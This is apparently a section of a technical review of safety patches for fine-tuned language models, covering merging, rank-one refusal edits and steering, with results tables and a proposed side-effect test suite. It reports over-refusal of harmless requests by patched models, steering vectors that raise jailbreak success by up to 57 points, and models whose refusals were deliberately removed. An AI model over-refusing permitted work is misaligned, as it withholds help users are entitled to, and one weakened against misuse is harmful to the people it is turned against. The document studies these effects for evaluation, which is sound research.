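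Averages can exaggerate gains too. Layer-wise merging raised Qwen's MMMLU average from 38.4% to 40.6%, almost entirely because the Bengali score rose from 17.4% to 24.4%. The Korean and Swahili scores hardly changed. Both Bengali scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, yet the original model scored 74.6% on Bengali reading comprehension. The grader probably rejected many of the original model's MMMLU answers because of their format, so the gain may reflect better formatting rather than new knowledge.

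The table wrongly lists the original Llama's Belebele average as 50.1%. The four scores in the table average 55.1%, so the merged model's 56.2% is a gain of about one point, not six.

### A merging curve for Chichewa and English

The clearest example of a trade-off between languages comes from a merge that adds a language rather than safety. In *BYOL*, Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemma-3-4B on Chichewa, a language of Malawi, and merged this expert model with Google's instruct model by linear interpolation, where λ is the expert's share.

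The average score on the Chichewa tests rose from 36.91 at λ = 0 to a peak of 51.73 at λ = 0.7. The English score peaked at 66.38 when λ was 0.3, then gradually declined.

The best average of the two languages was 58.08, at λ = 0.6. The merged model scored 50.89 in Chichewa at that setting, which implies about 65.3 in English. English was only about a point below its peak, while Chichewa had gained 14 points. The expert alone was worse than the instruct model in many other languages, and merging restored performance in nearly all of them.

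The same curve is useful to an organisation that already has a Chichewa expert model and wants to restore its safety by merging the instruct model back in, as Farn and colleagues did with other specialists. On ToxiGen, where higher scores are safer, the expert scored 42.5, the merged model 77.6 and the instruct model 81.5. The merged model regained most of the lost safety, and its Chichewa score was less than a point below the peak. But ToxiGen and the other two tests of bias and toxicity are in English, and Zamir and colleagues warn that merging alone is unlikely to guarantee safety across languages.

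A 12-billion-parameter merge of an instruct model and a Chichewa expert kept the instruct model's full ToxiGen score, even though the expert had 60% of the weight in the merge. When Hu and colleagues moved the same instruct model only a tenth of the way towards its base model, its score on the same test fell by 28 points. Part of the difference may be that the Chichewa expert had received instruction training and the base model had not. A strength that is safe in one merge may therefore not be safe in another.

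Merging models specialized in different languages has given mixed results. *Model Merging* (2026) reports that combining Italian, English, German and Dutch models raised ARC accuracy in all four languages, including a rise from 50% to 69% in Dutch. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) found that merging translation models lost most of what each had learned, and that the loss was worse where the base model translated poorly. A single model trained on all the languages together did well, so lack of capacity was not the cause. Neither paper tested a safety merge, but the translation result suggests that languages in which the base model is weak need the closest checking.

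### Replies in the wrong language

A patched model might also understand a Swahili question but answer it in English. Srivastav (2026) showed in *Steering the Language Axis* that steering a model along a single direction at run time can switch the language of its reply. In one experiment, steering Qwen3.5-2B towards English reduced the share of Chinese characters in its output from 89% to 0.1%, while a random vector of the same length left it at 87%. Steering towards English was more stable than steering away from it, and strong steering in late layers often made the text repetitive.

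Some safety patches seem more likely than others to weaken a model's abilities in other languages by accident. A refusal direction is the difference between the model's average activations on two sets of English prompts, so whatever marks a text as English should mostly cancel out. Merging a model with a safety expert trained only on English answers involves no such cancellation.

The evaluations of RESTA, Rank-One Safety Injection and layer-wise swapping did not measure how often models replied in the wrong language or how fluent they were in each language. Their other tests could easily miss both problems. A grader that checks only the final number in an MGSM solution would accept a correct solution written in English, and Wang and colleagues translated every reply into English before judging its safety.

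## Refusal of harmless requests and other changes in behaviour

A patch can raise a safety score simply by making the model refuse more requests of every kind. The model may then refuse harmless requests, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a frozen process. The original evaluations of RESTA, MergeAlign and SafeMERGE didn't test for such refusals. Han and Takahashi tested for them with their own rank-one patch and two competing methods, using models that other people had fine-tuned and published.

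### Four scores for each model

Han and Takahashi grouped 15 public benchmarks, with 12,538 prompts in all, into four scores from 0 to 100. The safety score rises as fewer harmful requests succeed, and the cyber score rises as fewer requests for help with cyberattacks succeed. The third score is the share of harmless requests that the model answers, measured on three sets of prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake. The fourth, general ability, is the average accuracy on MMLU and BBH. Han and Takahashi used about 60% of each benchmark's prompts to build the patch and the rest to score it.

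The fine-tuned models were chosen by hand from Hugging Face, with a preference for those with good documentation. Some write code or call tools, some act as safety filters, and a few had their refusals deliberately removed. Averages over these models don't describe Hugging Face's models as a whole.

Fine-tuning had already changed how often the models refused harmless requests. Qwen3-1.7B answered 46.4% of them, but its four fine-tuned versions averaged 26.3%. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered 27.4%, and eight related models averaged 30.0%. These rates are low partly because every model received a system prompt with an instruction to refuse unsafe requests. Over-refusal was the main problem for the Qwen models, and a patch that strengthens refusal can easily make it worse.

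### Three repairs on the same eight models

SafetyLock computes steering vectors from the instruct model and adds them to a fine-tuned model's activations at run time. RESTA adds a safety vector to the weights. Han and Takahashi applied both methods and their own patch to the eight models related to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The table gives average scores, with the change from the unpatched models in brackets.

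| Score | No patch | SafetyLock (steering) | RESTA (weight edit) | Han and Takahashi's patch (weight edit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 50.9 | 56.6 (+5.8) | 56.7 (+5.9) | 59.3 (+8.5) |
| Cyber | 56.1 | 60.7 (+4.6) | 58.4 (+2.2) | 59.1 (+2.9) |
| Harmless requests answered | 30.0 | 16.2 (−13.8) | 31.6 (+1.6) | 27.9 (−2.1) |
| General ability | 7.3 | 1.1 (−6.2) | 6.8 (−0.5) | 7.3 (0.0) |
| Average of the four | 36.1 | 33.6 (−2.4) | 38.4 (+2.3) | 38.4 (+2.3) |

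SafetyLock and RESTA produced almost the same safety score, but the models answered about half as many harmless requests under SafetyLock. An evaluation of safety alone would not have shown this difference. Han and Takahashi tested SafetyLock at only one strength, and a lower one might have done less damage.

RESTA performed better here than in earlier retests. Zhao and colleagues found that it made Llama-2 refuse many more harmless requests, and Djuhera and colleagues found large losses on GSM8K. These results can all be right, because the eight Llama models already refused 70% of harmless requests before patching, and none of the four scores comes from a test like GSM8K.

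The new patch beat RESTA on safety by 2.6 points, but the comparison was uneven. Han and Takahashi built their patch from prompts in the same benchmarks they used for scoring, while RESTA and SafetyLock relied on their authors' own data. Han and Takahashi didn't use any prompt for both purposes, but prompts from the same benchmark tend to be similar in wording and subject.

### A large loss behind a higher average

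The main version of the patch computes a separate direction for each layer and uses a strength (λ) of 0.2 on small models. Han and Takahashi also tried an older design, which takes one direction from a middle layer and applies it at λ = 1 to every layer and to the table of vectors that represent tokens at the input. A third version dropped the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts altogether. Its direction was simply the average activation over all the prompts, applied at λ = 0.5. All three are weight edits. On the Qwen3-1.7B fine-tunes, they changed the scores as follows:

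| Version | Safety | Cyber | Harmless requests answered | General ability | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction per layer | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
| One direction for all layers | +12.2 | +26.8 | −21.8 | −12.8 | +1.1 |
| Average of all prompts | +5.5 | +13.9 | −9.5 | −15.9 | −1.5 |

With one direction for all layers, the models answered only 4.6% of harmless requests, yet their average over the four scores rose. The average gives too much credit for refusals. A model that refused every request would score 100, 100, 0 and 0, for an average of 50, while the unpatched Qwen models average 43.3 and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct averages 40.2.

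The two contrast-based versions differ in strength, in the number of directions and in the parts of the model they edit, so comparing them doesn't show which difference prevented the damage. The third version is a useful control because it used no information about which prompts were harmful, yet it raised both the safety and cyber scores. On the Llama models, at λ = 1, the same kind of direction raised the four-score average by 2.1 points, almost as much as the main version's 2.3, although its safety gain was much smaller (2.0 points against 8.5). A modest rise in the safety score is therefore weak evidence that a patch has strengthened refusal of harmful requests in particular.

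### Larger models and models that got worse

Han and Takahashi tested only the main version on larger models, at λ = 0.4. On four fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B, safety rose by 1.3 points, and the share of harmless requests answered fell by 4.4. On four fine-tunes of Qwen3.5-27B, safety rose by 5.6 points and cyber by 3.1, but the share of harmless requests answered fell by 7.6 and general ability by 2.5. The 27-billion-parameter models answered 41.1% of the harmless requests before the patch, so they answered nearly a fifth fewer after it. They may have lost more than the small models because of their size, or because the patch was twice as strong.

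The four-score average fell in seven of the 20 fine-tuned models:

| Fine-tuned model | Base family | Change in average |
|---|---|---|
| Vikhr-Instruct (general assistant) | Llama-3.2-1B | −1.8 |
| CyberXP (assessment of cyber threats) | Llama-3.2-1B | −1.1 |
| code-instruct (programming) | Llama-3.2-1B | −2.0 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard (safety filter) | Llama-3.1-8B | −2.8 |
| Uncensored (refusals removed) | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.8 |
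| Abliterated (refusals removed) | Qwen3.5-27B | −2.3 |
| CodeForged (programming) | Qwen3.5-27B | −2.8 |

Vikhr-Instruct, CyberXP and Nemotron Safety Guard already scored higher than their instruct models before the patch, so they had little to regain. In CodeForged, some matrices had the wrong shape, so the patch was only partly applied.

Han and Takahashi measured the cosine between each fine-tuned model's refusal direction and its instruct model's, but it was a poor predictor of which models a patch would harm. The average score rose by 6.5 points for a model with a cosine of 0.18 and by 0.1 points for one with a cosine of 0.97.

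### Changing only the harmless prompts

A direction computed by subtracting harmless prompts from harmful ones depends on both sets. The main version of the patch took its harmless prompts from MMLU, BBH and the over-refusal benchmarks. Han and Takahashi replaced these with 2,427 ordinary instructions from Alpaca and changed nothing else. They tried this on Vikhr-Instruct and a version of Qwen3-1.7B fine-tuned on harmful conversations, both of which had become less willing to answer harmless requests.

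| Model and harmless prompts | Safety | Cyber | Harmless requests answered | General ability | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vikhr-Instruct, benchmark prompts | +0.5 | −2.4 | −4.8 | −0.6 | −1.8 |
| Vikhr-Instruct, Alpaca | +1.1 | −0.3 | +1.2 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen fine-tune, benchmark prompts | +4.6 | +1.4 | −4.2 | −0.9 | +0.2 |
| Qwen fine-tune, Alpaca | +1.6 | +3.2 | +4.5 | +1.8 | +2.8 |

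The result is surprising because subtracting harmless prompts that look dangerous should cancel the appearance of danger and leave only real harm, which should make them the better contrast. Han and Takahashi suggest that the subtraction instead pushes the model away from whatever it does when it answers such prompts. That explanation is incomplete, since the edit amplifies an activation's existing component along the direction, whether positive or negative.

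Two models are also too few to settle the question, and choosing these two may have exaggerated the effect. Both had done badly with the original patch, so a different patch would probably have looked better on them even if it were no better overall. Still, the swings of 6.0 and 8.7 points are large compared with the main version's average loss of about two points on small models.

### Scores near zero and judges who disagree

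The small models' general-ability scores were too low to show much damage. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored only 16.9, although guessing earns about 25% on MMLU, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. Its fine-tuned relatives averaged 7.3. SafetyLock lowered that average by 6.2 points, nearly as far as it could fall. The new patch's change of 0.0 is therefore weak evidence about its effect on knowledge or reasoning. Han and Takahashi acknowledge this and rely on the larger models for evidence of lost ability.

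The judging is a more serious weakness. The three judges, Qwen3.5-27B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B, chose between two labels and agreed unanimously in 22.4% of cases, less than the 25% expected from coin tosses. Qwen and Gemma gave the same label in only 36.2% of cases. Such low agreement suggests that the judges apply different standards, which is worse than random error because it doesn't average out.

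One cause may be the judges' instructions, which on eight of the 15 benchmarks included the model's answer but not the question. In one case, most of the judges labelled an answer as a refusal even though it began with the date the cartoon character Pikachu first appeared.

The next table shows how the main patch's effects depend on the judge. The single-judge figures leave out three of the small models because their scores didn't match the main results closely enough.

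| Judge | Llama-3.2-1B: safety | Harmless requests answered | Qwen3-1.7B: safety | Harmless requests answered | Qwen3.5-27B: safety | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | +8.5 | −2.1 | +3.5 | −1.9 | +5.6 | −7.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +12.1 | −0.7 | −3.0 | +0.6 | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.1 | −1.4 | +2.0 | −0.9 | +7.0 | −10.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.1 | −2.5 | −22.0 | −0.5 | +4.3 | −3.6 |

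After the patch, the Qwen3-1.7B models' safety scores rose by 3.5 points or fell by 22, depending on which judge scored the same answers. The increase in refusals of harmless requests in the 27-billion-parameter models also disappears when only the largest judge's scores are used.

A fourth model checked a sample of the majority's labels and agreed with 95.4% of them on MMLU, 67.5% on a set of harmless requests and 52.5% on a set of cyber requests. The new patch's 2.6-point lead over RESTA therefore deserves little weight. SafetyLock's 13.8-point loss on harmless requests and the 21.8-point loss from using one direction for all layers are harder to attribute to judging, though Han and Takahashi don't report single-judge scores for either result.

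### Flattery, politics and morality

After a safety patch, an engineer is more likely to check for over-refusal than to check whether the model has become more flattering or changed its political leanings. In *STEERINGSAFETY*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) measured such changes with 17 datasets. They used five methods to steer Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to hallucinate less, show less social bias, or answer harmful requests. The last goal is the opposite of a safety patch's, and steering the models in the other direction wouldn't necessarily reverse the side effects.

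They call unintended change "entanglement" and compute it over the n datasets that don't measure the target behaviour:

entanglement = √( (1/n) × Σ (score after − score before)² )

Squaring the changes stops gains and losses from cancelling out. If one score rises by 10 points and another falls by 10, the average change is zero but the entanglement is 10.

Social behaviours and moral or political judgments changed most. The social tests measure flattery, favouring certain brands, claiming human traits and trying to keep the user talking. Entanglement in the most affected category exceeded 10% in Llama and was around 5% in the other two models, while for reasoning it stayed below 2% in every case. Siu and colleagues measured reasoning with GPQA and ARC-Challenge, so an engineer who relied on tests like these would have missed most of the change. Because both tests are multiple choice, they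 might not have detected damage to written reasoning either.

The direction of a side effect often depended on the model. Steering against statements that contradict the supplied text, one kind of hallucination, moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Steering towards answering harmful requests made Llama's moral judgments and explicit bias much worse but had almost no effect on Qwen's. The same steering made both models less likely to distort a user's opinion when rewording it.

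Some of the steering didn't achieve its aim. Siu and colleagues rate each method by dividing its intended effect by its entanglement, and for hallucination in Gemma this ratio was negative for four of the five methods. Entanglement can't be negative, so a negative ratio must mean that the target behaviour got worse, although Siu and colleagues interpret it as more entanglement than improvement.

By default, Siu and colleagues screened the vectors for large changes to the model's predictions on ordinary instructions. Without this screening, entanglement often more than doubled. Entanglement fell when they steered only on prompts that a detector recognised as relevant, with little or no loss of the intended effect on harmfulness and hallucination. This approach worked poorly for bias, probably because bias prompts resemble ordinary ones and triggered the steering too often. A fixed weight edit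 can't include such a detector. However, one of the five methods has an equivalent among weight edits, because it deletes a direction from the activations throughout the model, much as Han and Takahashi's formula does at λ = −1.

### Measuring 67 behaviours at once

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) took a more systematic approach, steering each behaviour in turn and recording what happened to all the others. They listed 67 behaviours, including concision, empathy and detection of harmful intent, and used Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each behaviour they computed a steering vector from contrasting prompts and kept it only if it reliably changed that behaviour, which left about 50 vectors per model.

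Ong and colleagues then steered with each vector at five strengths on 96 prompts, drawing four answers each time. A separate model, Gemma-4-31B, rated the answers on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. Each entry in the cross-effect matrix is the slope of a rating against strength, multiplied by the range of strengths. If steering towards concision lowers the empathy rating from 2.8 to 2.5 over the full range, the entry is −0.3. They limited the strengths so that the text remained fluent. They added the same vector at every token, so the results also apply to a bias edit.

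Between a third and a half of the entries were statistically significant. A typical vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviours, and the median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points. In a small control experiment, random vectors changed ratings by about 0.007 points. The largest side effects were as big as many intended effects. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised the rating for initiative by 1.09 points. Steering towards detection of harmful intent, which is closer to a safety patch, changed nine other behaviours in that model, while steering towards initiative changed 36.

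A single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers accounts for about 64% of the variation in the matrix, so a safety vector that makes answers shorter may also reduce examples, explanations and initiative.

Side effects between two behaviours were often one-way, or had opposite signs depending on which behaviour was steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where both effects were significant, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. The angle between two vectors cannot predict these differences, because it is the same whichever vector comes first. The best measure of similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

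Ong and colleagues propose a forecast that treats the two behaviours differently. From ordinary, unsteered answers, they fit a matrix A that predicts activations a few layers later. They also fit a probe r for each behaviour, which estimates its rating from those later activations. The predicted effect of steering vector v on the behaviour is

rᵀAv

If A swaps the two numbers in an activation, steering along v = (1, 0) becomes (0, 1), and a probe r = (0, −2) predicts a lower rating even though v and r are perpendicular. The forecast predicted the sign correctly for 68% to 78% of the effects it ranked in the largest tenth, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It predicted the order of effects less well, with rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.39. The size of a side effect depended mainly on which behaviour was at risk, since some behaviours change easily under almost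 any steering.

Human ratings give the judge model's scores limited support. One researcher rated samples for 15 behaviours without seeing those scores, and the two sets of ratings met the team's standard for agreement on only four behaviours, including empathy and detection of harmful intent. A second judge model agreed closely with the first, but two models can make the same mistake.

### Steering and resistance to misuse

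Steering vectors unrelated to safety can change how well a model resists misuse, as Li and Kasneci found for three traits. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested nine run-time vectors, including ones for sycophancy, openness and hallucination, in six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. They gave the models 100 harmful requests, both as written and with two simple attacks. On the plain requests, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With the attacks, it raised the rate by as much as 57 points or lowered it by as much as 50, depending on the vector.

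A vector that improved resistance to attacks could also cause over-refusal. In the Qwen models, steering towards opposition to gay and transgender rights made attacks less successful, but the models also refused many more harmless requests. Steering towards the model's awareness of being a text model made attacks more successful and led the models to refuse fewer harmless requests. Neither vector came from examples of refusal, so an engineer would have had little reason to expect these changes.

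Li and colleagues attribute the vectors' effects on attack success to overlap with the refusal direction. For one type of attack, a vector's cosine with the refusal direction correlated with its effect on attack success at −0.92 to −0.95 in five of the six models, and the smallest model showed no such relationship. But when they removed the overlapping part from each vector, the average change in attack success shrank by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. If the overlap were the whole cause, most of the change should have disappeared. Refusal may involve several directions, or later layers may restore the removed part.

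They also conclude that steering hardly affected general ability, which their figures don't fully support. Steering's largest effect on Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score was a 12.3-point rise from 46.1%. But the four Qwen models' scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, stayed the same to one decimal place under every vector. Steering that changes MMLU this much would probably change at least some TriviaQA scores, so it may not have been active in that test.

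Ong and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the refusal direction. In three versions of their test on Gemma-3-4B, a vector's cosine similarity with that direction correlated only weakly with its effect on refusal (0.01, 0.24 and 0.05). Li and colleagues had tested a few vectors, often at high strength, against attacks, while Ong and colleagues used many vectors at milder strengths and rated refusal on mostly ordinary prompts. A strong overlap with the refusal direction may well be a warning sign under attack, but a small overlap does not guarantee that refusal will stay the same in everyday use.

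## What a test suite for side effects should include

No published suite covers all the abilities that patches and steering have damaged. Han and Takahashi's 15 benchmarks leave out calibration, instruction following, long-context retrieval and other languages. Siu and colleagues' suite covers more of a model's social behaviour and includes a long-context reasoning test, on which steering had minimal effect. But they built it for run-time steering, and it includes little written mathematics.

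The proposed suite below combines parts of existing suites with other tests. Researchers' recommendations are credited by name. Anything without a named source, including the choice of tests and the numbers of questions, is original to this proposal. Nobody has yet tried the whole suite on a patched model.

### Ten abilities and how to test them

| Ability | Test | Measure | Failure it would catch |
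|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro, with written answers | Accuracy | Lost facts, and refusals that letter probabilities would hide |
| Multi-step reasoning | GSM8K, or the harder MATH-500 for stronger models | Accuracy and share of answers finished | Solutions that never reach a result |
| Long free text | 200 open-ended prompts | Shares of answers that repeat, never end or break a requested format | Loops and garbled passages |
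| Calibration and abstention | The same MMLU-Pro questions, with and without "I don't know" as an option | ECE, average confidence and share declined | Confident mistakes, or declining questions the model could answer |
| Instruction following | IFBench | Share of prompts with every constraint met | Ignored limits and formats |
| Retrieval | RULER at 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 tokens and at the longest length in use | Accuracy at each length | Losses that appear only in long prompts |
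| Other languages | MMMLU and MGSM | Accuracy and share of replies in the right language, for each language | A large loss in one language |
| Over-refusal | FalseReject and the harmless prompts of PatchBench-Local | Share answered | Refusals triggered by alarming words |
| Truthfulness and sycophancy | TruthfulQA and the flattery tests that Siu and colleagues used | Share of answers both true and informative; agreement with a user's mistaken opinion | Repeated misconceptions and flattery |
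| Tool use | Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard | Share of calls with the right function and arguments | Commands that are nearly right but don't run |

Some of these tests are old, and the best current models have little left to gain on them. That matters less here than when comparing leading models, because a side-effect test only needs room for the score to fall. A score near guessing is a worse problem because it can hardly drop. Very easy tests, however, reveal only heavy damage. For example, steering that badly hurt retrieval from long prompts barely affected retrieval at 1,000 tokens.

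Long free text needs more than one measure. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) scores the coherence of fine-tuned models' answers by computing each answer's perplexity under the original model and rejecting answers above 50. This catches gibberish, but a model stuck in a loop produces text that is easy to predict, so its perplexity can be low. The suite therefore also needs to count repeated passages. It should count answers that never end, too. When Raj steered four models and let them write up to 4,096 tokens, 12 of 288 sets of matched answers still contained one that didn't finish, all from Llama-3.1-8B. Raj removed those sets before judging the rest, but a test for side effects should count them as failures.

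Many over-refusal tests exist, and *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) uses five: XSTest, FalseReject, EvoRefuse, PHTest and OKTest. Because these lists are fixed, they may omit harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones a given patch was built to block, and the patch may cause most of its wrongful refusals on those prompts.

*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail et al., 2026) proposes a test for side effects that starts from harmful prompts a particular model has answered. For each one, a language model writes 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings, and ten harmless prompts. Five of the harmless prompts keep the structure of the original and five reuse its alarming words. A good patch makes the model refuse the original and its variants but still answer the harmless prompts. The paper tried four methods of run-time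 steering and found that refusals of the harmless prompts could rise severely while MMLU scores hardly changed. The procedure doesn't depend on steering, so it would work equally well for a weight edit.

### Checking that the unpatched model works

A patch can look harmless, or even helpful, because something was already wrong with the model. One example is a weight edit from November 2026 that was unrelated to safety. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to make the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics by editing its weights directly. Astra changed 0.016% of them, and accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

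The edit closely resembles a safety patch. In two matrices, Astra replaced 64 columns W_J with

W_J − 6u(uᵀW_J)

where u is a direction that separates repetitive text from normal text. This is Han and Takahashi's formula with λ = −6, applied to a few columns, so it reverses the component along u and makes it five times as large. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, accordingly describe it as a form of activation steering whose strength depends on the current activation.

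The unedited model had been getting stuck. In 93% of its MATH-500 answers it repeated itself until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Takehi and colleagues said openly that the edit worked by ending these loops, which the model's own documentation warns about. What they didn't establish was how much of the gain would have been available without touching the weights. Yang, Wang and Bai (2026), in *Steering Out of the Loop*, reran the edit and compared it with simply turning off the model's "thinking" mode, in which it writes out long reasoning before answering:

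| Setting | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 answers finished | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, thinking on | 7.6% | 7.1% | 13.7% |
| Unedited, thinking off | 48.6% | 85.9% | 58.1% |
| Edited, thinking on | 51.7% | 69.1% | 67.6% |

Turning thinking off recovered 93% of the edit's gain on MATH-500 and 82% on GSM8K. The unedited model could already do most of this mathematics, and 98.6% of the MATH-500 answers it finished were correct. The edit still has some value, since across three tests a single answer from the edited model was correct 3.1 to 9.3 points more often than one from the best alternative setting.

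Other scores rose for the same reason. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reports that the IFEval score rose from 21.0% to 62.3% after the edit. Someone who saw only those scores might conclude that the edit had taught the model to follow instructions. Astra couldn't produce a meaningful gain in mathematics on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops.

A large gain in accuracy can also hide a loss. On the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, the edit raised accuracy from 40.7% to 62.4%. But Yang and colleagues also examined questions that the unedited model finished only some of the time. When the edit turned an unfinished answer into a finished one, the result was right 84.6% of the time, 5.5 percentage points less often than the unedited model's own finished answers to the same questions. A safety patch that happened to shorten answers could raise accuracy and hide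 a loss in the same way. A test suite should therefore report the share of finished answers separately and compare accuracy on questions that both models finish.

Length limits can cause the same confusion in models that don't loop. In *Edits Without Abilities*, Hennara, Hreden and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 edit the same Qwen model to answer mathematics questions about images, with replies limited to 256 tokens. About two thirds of the original model's replies reached the limit, so Claude made an edit that shortened them. The edited model's practice score rose, but its accuracy on a separate test fell from 24.8% to 19.9% in one run and 17.1% in another.

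The software that runs the model can also lower its scores. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) tested a compressed version of Llama-3.3-70B whose average score appeared to fall from 57.2% to 17.7%. A spot check with different software showed a much smaller drop, which suggested a bug.

Before applying a patch, an engineer should run the unpatched model with its developer's recommended settings, count the unfinished and unreadable answers, and examine a few dozen of them. If a different prompt format or token limit fixes many failures, the tests should use it for both the patched and unpatched models.

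### What to compare the patched model with

The unpatched model shows what the patch changed, but it can't show why, or whether another repair would have done better. The suite therefore uses five comparisons:

| Comparison | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Unpatched fine-tuned model | The total effect of the patch |
| Unpatched model, run a second time | How many answers change by chance |
| Original instruct model | Whether fine-tuning or the patch caused a loss |
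| Random edits of equal size | Whether any change of that size would do similar damage |
| A safety prompt, or brief fine-tuning on safety examples | Whether the patch is worth using at all |

Two edits with the same λ can differ in size. The matrix in the first example of a rank-one edit has rows (2, 1) and (0, 3). With v = (1, 0) and λ = 0.2, the edit has one nonzero row, (0.4, 0.2), and a size of 0.447 (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). With v = (0, 1) and the same λ, the nonzero row is (0, 0.6), so the edit is about a third larger. Matching the original edit's size requires lowering λ to about 0.149.

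A random edit may still disturb the model too little to be a fair control, because most random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have little to do with anything the model computes. An engineer could scale the random edits until they disturb unrelated predictions as much as the patch does, as Raj did for steering with 48 prompts and a tolerance of 10%. If these random edits lower GSM8K scores as much as the patch does, the patch is probably too strong. If only the patch lowers them, the problem is more likely its direction, and an engineer should rebuild the patch instead of weakening it.

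Task vectors need a control other than random noise, because fine-tuning concentrates its changes in certain directions and noise spreads them evenly. For a safety vector, the equivalent of Raj's shuffled-label control would be to fine-tune a copy of the model for the same number of steps on data with safe and harmful answers mixed up at random.

Comparing a patch's side effects with those of another repair is fair only if both make the model about equally safe. Brief fine-tuning is a serious alternative, since ten safety examples were enough to restore refusal in one of Guo and colleagues' fine-tuned models. If brief fine-tuning blocks 95% of harmful requests and the patch blocks 80%, the engineer should adjust one of them until the rates are similar before comparing GSM8K scores.

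### Several strengths and separate prompts

Because damage can rise steeply with λ, the proposal is to run the full suite at the chosen λ and a shorter version at 0.5, 1.25 and 1.5 times that value. A patch whose scores drop sharply at 1.25λ is a poor choice for reuse on other fine-tuned models, since the patch may have a stronger effect on some of them at the same λ.

The engineer needs separate groups of prompts for building the patch, choosing λ, and running the final test. Raj's experiments kept these groups separate, and Hennara and colleagues' results illustrate the risk of reusing prompts. Over many rounds of trial and error, their agent improved its English text-recognition score by 0.25 on the questions it was working with, but by only 0.09 on questions it had set aside. For Arabic documents, a gain of 0.114 almost disappeared on the set-aside questions. They recommend that a person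 freeze the edit and run the final test, which they kept on a separate machine.

Building the patch from some benchmarks and testing it on others would be stricter than splitting each benchmark, as Han and Takahashi did. For example, XSTest could supply harmless prompts for building the patch, and FalseReject could be kept for the final test.

### How many questions a test needs

When the unpatched and patched models answer the same n questions, each question scores −1 if the patch turns a right answer into a wrong one, +1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the change in accuracy. Its standard error is about √(p/n), where p is the share of questions with a nonzero score.

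A result counts as statistically significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of getting such a result, the true loss δ must be larger by another 0.84 standard errors. So δ = 2.8√(p/n), or

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² p/δ²

If 10% of answers change, detecting a two-point loss takes about 7.84 × 0.10/0.02² = 1,960 questions. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compared two systems whose answers differed on 35 of 200 questions, or 17.5%, so the comparison could reliably detect only a gap of 8.3 points or more.

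The next table gives the smallest loss that common tests can detect with 80% probability.

| Test | Questions | 5% of answers change | 10% change | 20% change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM, one language | 250 | 4.0 points | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| IFBench | 300 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 7.2 |
| IFEval | 541 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

A short trial run gives an estimate of p, the share of answers that change. In Kübler and colleagues' experiments, 1.3% of answers changed when they ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice with identical settings, because of tiny rounding differences. Compressed versions of the model changed 4% to 13% of answers. A high p doesn't by itself indicate damage. Two compressed versions each changed about 9% of answers, but one was as accurate as the original and the other lost 0.8 points of accuracy.

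These calculations require each model's result on every question, but papers usually report only totals. A reader who has only the totals must treat the two scores as independent. At 50% accuracy and p = 0.10, this makes the standard error more than twice as large, so detecting the same loss would take five times as many questions. Anyone who publishes a patch should therefore also publish which questions each model got right.

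Standard calculators can also underestimate how many questions a test needs. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared models with 65% and 60% accuracy and a correlation of 0.30 between their answers. Detecting the difference required 1,028 questions, but a common shortcut with three well-known tools gave 515.

Related prompts provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If a model wrongly refuses one harmless prompt about killing a frozen process, it will probably refuse a similar one. Fifty groups of ten related prompts, with results correlated at 0.3 within each group, provide about as much information as 500/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or 135, independent prompts. Retrieval tests that reuse one long text have the same problem.

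If a suite runs ten independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Kübler and colleagues describe several ways to combine tests. One pools all the questions, which works best when a patch does slight damage everywhere. Another finds the test with the largest drop relative to its standard error, then simulates how large the largest drop would be if every changed answer were equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The second method suits safety patches better, because a patch like RESTA can badly damage one ability and hardly affect the others.

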